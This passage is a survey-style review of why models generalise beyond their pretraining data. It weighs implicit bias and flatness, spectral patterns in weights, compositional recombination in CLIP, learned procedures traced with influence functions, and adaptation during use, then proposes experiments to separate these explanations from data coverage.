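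In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that models with the same pre-training loss can perform differently on downstream tasks. They generated simplified text, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss, and trained models to fill in hidden words until their loss was close to that minimum. They then kept each model's features fixed and trained a simple classifier on them to identify parts of a sentence's underlying grammar.

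| Source of the features | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with an added objective meant to spoil transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| The correct probability of every possible word | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The last row uses the right answers to the pretraining task as its features, instead of features from a trained network. These features give the best possible loss but transferred worst, so predicting words well can't be the whole reason that language models transfer. Larger networks also transferred 2.0 to 6.9 points better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss.

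Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to *flatness*, which is how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. They measure it by adding up the curvature of the loss over all the weights, with a lower total meaning a flatter solution. On a third task, the ordinary model had a total curvature of 8.0 and scored 55.7%, while the sabotaged one had a total curvature of 19.3 and scored 50.2%.

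Training may find flat solutions because it uses small random batches of text. No model can predict every hidden word, so each batch keeps changing the weights even after the average loss has stopped falling. These changes vary more where the loss curves more steeply, and together they slowly move the weights towards flatter solutions. Liu and colleagues prove this for the simplest training algorithm with very small steps, but they trained their models with AdamW.

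They also prove that flatness leads to extrapolation in one very simple case. A one-layer network learns to fill in a hidden bracket in strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. It can do so by counting the two kinds or by memorising strings with a large set of random features. Counting is the flatter solution, and it also works on unbalanced strings, which never appear in pretraining. Here, narrow data teaches a rule that works outside that data. However, most of their experiments tested models on text from the pretraining distribution, so they show little about distribution shift.

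*Position* (2024) extends the argument to large language models. It points out that models with nearly perfect loss can still behave differently from each other on inputs outside the training distribution, so something about the model or its training must make one behaviour more likely than another.

A more realistic test changes the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, pretrained language models with up to 3 billion parameters on several data sources, such as code and mathematics. When the best weights for one source are far from the best for another, ordinary training settles on a compromise. At each step, Nexus makes several small, successive trial updates, each on a randomly chosen source, and uses the total change in the weights as the direction for the real update. This favours directions that help several sources at once.

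On the largest model, Nexus reached almost the same pretraining loss as ordinary training but lowered the loss on out-of-distribution text by 0.012. Accuracy rose by 15% on GSM8K's maths word problems, 8% on a harder maths test and 4% on a coding test. Chen and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each task's loss is a bowl of the same curvature:

> expected loss on a new task = pretraining loss + curvature × spread of the tasks' best weights ÷ number of training tasks

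Halving the spread helps exactly as much as doubling the number of tasks, so the optimiser and the variety of the data both reduce the same error. The formula assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. It therefore explains how a model can generalise better from broad data, but not how a model could generalise without such data.

Flatness has been a weaker predictor after fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), from the AI company Baseten, fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama models on four customer datasets. Among models with the same loss, a closely related measure of flatness did not reliably improve predictions of quality. The Muon optimiser found flatter solutions on all four datasets. Models trained with it did no better at their own tasks but kept more of their general ability to follow instructions.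 This gives flatness some support, though Muon also reached a slightly lower loss.

Another reason for doubt is that in *LLMs on the Line*, changing the network design or the optimiser settings had less than a tenth of the effect of changing the data. But a bias shared by all the usual training methods could matter a great deal for generalisation, and comparing those methods with each other wouldn't reveal it.

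### Patterns in the weights

If training biases a model towards robust or fragile solutions, that bias may be detectable in the finished weights. Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, looked for it in 116 foundation models for text, images, proteins and other kinds of data. A layer's weights form a matrix that amplifies some patterns in its input more than others. The matrix's *singular values*, which together make up its spectrum, measure how strongly it amplifies each pattern. Layers can differ in whether the amplification is concentrated in a few patterns or spread over many.

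Bae and colleagues calculated several statistics of this kind and compared them with how much accuracy each model lost under a distribution shift. They grouped the models in different ways and chose the best statistic for each group:

| How the models were grouped | Average strength of correlation |
|---|---|
| All together | 0.245 |
| By training method | 0.478 |
| By network design | 0.745 |
| By both | 0.824 |
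| By both, using number of parameters instead of the spectrum | 0.686 |

They conclude that network design and training method together shape the spectrum, which governs robustness. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the 15 groups in the finest division have only 5 to 16 models each, and both the statistic and its direction can change from group to group. A statistic unrelated to robustness has a 1 in 60 chance of ranking five models in perfect order of robustness, forwards or backwards, and the chance of finding such a match is higher when researchers can choose among several statistics. In six of the groups, the number of parameters predicted robustness at least as well as the chosen statistic.

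Predictions recorded before testing are more convincing. For 11 models of brain recordings, Bae and colleagues fixed the statistic and its direction in advance and found a correlation of 0.822. They also confirmed the predicted direction for protein and genome models, but each test compared only two models. They had separately ranked one of the protein models as fragile, but it was the more robust of the two.

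Bae and colleagues then tried to improve robustness directly. Keeping only the 64 strongest directions in a model's features reduced the loss of accuracy under shift by 24%, but the model kept only 87.5% of its standard accuracy. A model that starts with lower accuracy has less accuracy to lose, so this may not be a gain in effective robustness. In a related experiment on 13 language models, an average gain of 0.008 under shift came with a loss of 0.308 on standard data. They acknowledge that they haven't separated greater robustness from lower standard accuracy.

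Even a reliable pattern in the weights wouldn't rule out coverage, because the training data shape the weights too. The most useful comparisons are therefore between models trained on the same data. Five RWKV language models trained on the same text collection differed in robustness, so something besides coverage must have mattered. The simplest candidate is size, since parameter count ranked the models by robustness just as well as the spectrum did.

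### Recombining familiar parts

A thousand kinds of object can form about half a million pairs, but a model that can learn each object separately doesn't need to see every pair in training. If models learn this way, they should do well on a new pair whenever both objects are common in the training data. How often the objects appeared together shouldn't matter, whereas the strict coverage explanation predicts that it will.

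*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* compared these predictions using real photographs. CLIP had to find the picture that matched a caption, or the caption that matched a picture, and succeeded if the correct match was among its top ten results. The researchers searched each model's pretraining data for 945 object names and selected the test examples whose objects had never all appeared together in that data.

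When matching captions to pictures, CLIP did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones, but it did slightly worse on the new ones when matching pictures to captions. Success rose roughly in a straight line with the objects' average frequency, except in the best models, which were already close to perfect. This average is the geometric mean, which one rare object pulls down sharply. If one object appears a million times and another a hundred times, their geometric mean is 10,000, whereas their ordinary average is about 500,000. The rarest object in a picture therefore limits how well CLIP does. Every fitted relationship was statistically significant, but the frequencies may still not predict individual results accurately.

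Some of the combinations may not have been new. The researchers counted objects with the method of Udandarao and colleagues, which misses anything the caption doesn't name, and captions often leave out things in the background. By this count, 89% to 98% of the test pictures contained new combinations, compared with 17% to 44% of the test captions. CLIP may well have trained on pictures that showed many of these combinations but had captions that left out some of the objects. The test can also be easy, because if only one picture in the collection shows a giraffe, CLIP can find the giraffe with the umbrella without detecting the umbrella.

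The synthetic-image experiment in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* is the best evidence against pure recombination, because CLIP did worse on less familiar pairs of concepts even when each concept was common. Across all pairs, familiarity and accuracy had a correlation of 0.97. The pattern also appeared in larger models that use CLIP to process images, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.62 on two visual question-answering tests.

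Both results could be right. CLIP seems able to recombine objects, since its accuracy drops on unfamiliar pairs but doesn't collapse. However, it doesn't learn the objects completely independently. Objects may also be an unusually easy case. GPT-4 did poorly at combining Python with counting from 1, and the letter-puzzle models failed almost completely on new pairs of familiar operations. In those tasks, each part changes what the model has to do with the other, whereas a giraffe looks much the same with or without an umbrella next to it.

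### Learned procedures

A model might learn a method for multiplication from a limited number of examples and apply it to new numbers, as people do. Its answer would then depend on many documents that use the method rather than on a few that contain the answer.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the documents behind individual answers. The direct way would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see how the answer changes, but nobody could afford to do this for millions of documents. *Influence functions* estimate the effect without retraining. They ask how much the probability of an answer would change if one document had counted slightly more in training:

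> influence = −(slope of the answer's log-probability) × (slope of the document's loss) ÷ (curvature of the training loss)

In an invented model with a single weight, raising the weight increases the answer's log-probability at a rate of 3 and lowers the document's loss at a rate of 2. The curvature, which measures how strongly the rest of the training data resists any change to the weight, is 4. Giving the document slightly more importance in training would therefore move the weight up by 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 for each unit of extra importance, and raise the answer's log-probability by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Real models have billions of weights, so each rate becomes a long list of numbers and the curvature becomes a matrix too large to calculate exactly, which Ruis and colleagues approximated.

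They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple maths questions, which included calculating the slope between two points. The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers:

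| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Maths questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps elsewhere in the sample, but the documents containing them had little influence. The highly influential documents often explained a method instead. For all 20 slope questions, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included some that showed how to calculate a slope, either in code or as a formula.

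A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Factual questions mostly didn't show this pattern. The maths questions' shared wording doesn't seem to explain it, because similarly worded questions that required no calculation mostly didn't show it either.

The main weakness is the sample, which contained only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining data. Highly influential documents with the exact answers could have been missing from it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and for questions whose influential documents are so clearly relevant. They also ignored the influence of fine-tuning. They tested the method by removing influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retraining, which lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random, but they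 didn't repeat this test for pretraining.

The models were trained on plenty of documents about calculating slopes, so the task was covered. These results are strong evidence against coverage for simple maths only if coverage requires the same problem to be in the training data. Ruis and colleagues also chose problems that the models could already solve reliably, and found a shared method only within each type of problem. GPT-4's trouble with base 9 suggests that learned procedures can be narrow.

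Training on data with no ordinary subject matter could show whether procedures transfer more widely. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that pretraining on sequences generated by simple algorithms significantly improved later performance on algorithmic problems, and that particular kinds of sequence improved particular skills. A model can therefore benefit from data that share no facts with the later task, but the choice of data still matters. This fits a version of the coverage explanation in which training has to include the right procedures rather than the right subjects.

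### Adapting during use

The explanations so far concern what a model learns before anyone uses it. A model can also change its behaviour during use, by learning from examples in the prompt, reasoning for longer or using outside tools. For instance, worked examples helped GPT-4 with base-9 arithmetic, and a different harness helped Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Neither of these changed the pretraining data, so coverage can't explain the improvements.

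Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that a model cannot handle some inputs without outside help. They describe a *parameter coverage ceiling*, a limit on what any practical adjustment of a model's weights can achieve. Private documents and facts from after training lie beyond this ceiling because neither the weights nor the question contains the necessary information. The paper also places exact arithmetic on long numbers beyond it. A model can instead search for yesterday's news, use a calculator for a twenty-digit multiplication, and refer a question to a person when neither would help.

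They call a system "agentic" only if it detects what is unfamiliar about an input, chooses between different responses, uses something outside the model, and checks the result and tries again if necessary. At least one of the available responses must update the model's weights. They acknowledge that many existing systems meet only some of these conditions, and that outside help brings new failures, since a search can return the wrong document and errors can build up over several steps.

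The paper offers no new experiments. Its formal result, that a system with extra resources can do more if those resources supply something the model lacks, is true almost by definition. The argument is convincing for new facts but much less so for arithmetic, because the cited evidence of failure is from 2023, and a model that writes out its working can solve problems it couldn't solve in one step.

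Outside help, such as a search engine, also can't account for most of the robustness described so far. CLIP classified sketches without searching, and Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 without tools. A model that does use a search engine can succeed because the search supplies relevant text that pretraining lacked. Kandpal and colleagues found the same when they added the right paragraph to questions about rare facts. The model still benefits from similar material, but gets it from the prompt instead of its weights.

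Longer reasoning can depend on coverage too. Wang and colleagues suggest breaking an unfamiliar problem into parts that are each familiar to the model or one of its tools. For example, base-7 sums solved by converting to base 10 may be rare in pretraining even if every step is common.

Learning from the prompt is harder to explain by similarity to the training data. In the cap experiments, transformers learned regression tasks in directions absent from training, but only after training on enough varied tasks. Their ability to adapt therefore depended on the breadth of the training data.

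### Which of these compete with broad pretraining?

*Breadth* means that the pretraining data contain many kinds of input and task. *Overlap* means that the inputs or tasks a model is given in use resemble some of those in the data. The coverage explanation is that breadth helps by creating overlap, but one can accept that breadth helps and reject that overlap is the reason.

Recombination, learned procedures and in-context learning each explain differently how breadth helps a model generalise. Showing a model robins in many settings makes it easier for it to separate the bird from its background. Calculating slopes with many different numbers makes a general formula more useful than a list of answers, and training on many tasks makes it worthwhile to use the examples in the prompt. If these accounts are right, broad pretraining does explain generalisation, but often without a close match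 between training and test data. Recombination is also compatible with the coverage explanation on the looser definition of coverage, where familiar parts are enough.

Implicit bias is closer to a true rival explanation because it can work on narrow data, as the bracket-counting network shows. But so far that proof covers only a very simple network, and the best evidence from larger models comes from Nexus, which relies on several data sources. Search and other tools are a different kind of alternative to pretraining because they supply information that the model never learned. They can explain why a complete system succeeds where its model alone would fail, but not why a model used without them generalises.

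### Experiments that would separate them from coverage

The existing results leave room for overlap mostly because researchers couldn't control what was in the training data. Each of the following experiments controls it and changes one thing:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result if overlap explains success | Result if the alternative does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | Train CLIP on photographs alone with two different optimisers, stop at the same loss, and test on drawings | Equal accuracy | One optimiser gives higher accuracy |
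| Recombination | Delete all images that show two common objects together; for comparison, delete as many images of each object without the other | Accuracy on the pair falls further when the joint images are gone | Accuracy is the same in both cases |
| Learned procedures | Delete all worked slope problems in one range of numbers; for comparison, delete as many slope problems at random | The model does worse in the missing range | The model does equally well in that range |
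| Adaptation during use | Give a model worked examples of a task far from any in its known training set, then repeat with the answers shuffled | Correct examples help no more than shuffled ones | Only correct examples help |

The recombination experiment is probably the most practical, because LAION is searchable and researchers have already retrained CLIP many times. It would need a better way to find objects that captions don't mention, or some of the joint images would remain. The experiment on procedures is harder, since a language model's training data may describe the same calculation in words, code or a table, and a search would have to find every version.

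Two optimisers could give the same accuracy because neither has a useful implicit bias or because both have the same one, so a tie would be less informative about implicit bias than a difference. Comparing AdamW with a method designed to behave differently, such as Nexus, would make a tie easier to interpret.

The test of UNICON with mismatched examples was a version of the adaptation experiment. To repeat it on a frontier model, outside researchers would need the developer to disclose which tasks the model was trained on or let them search the training data.
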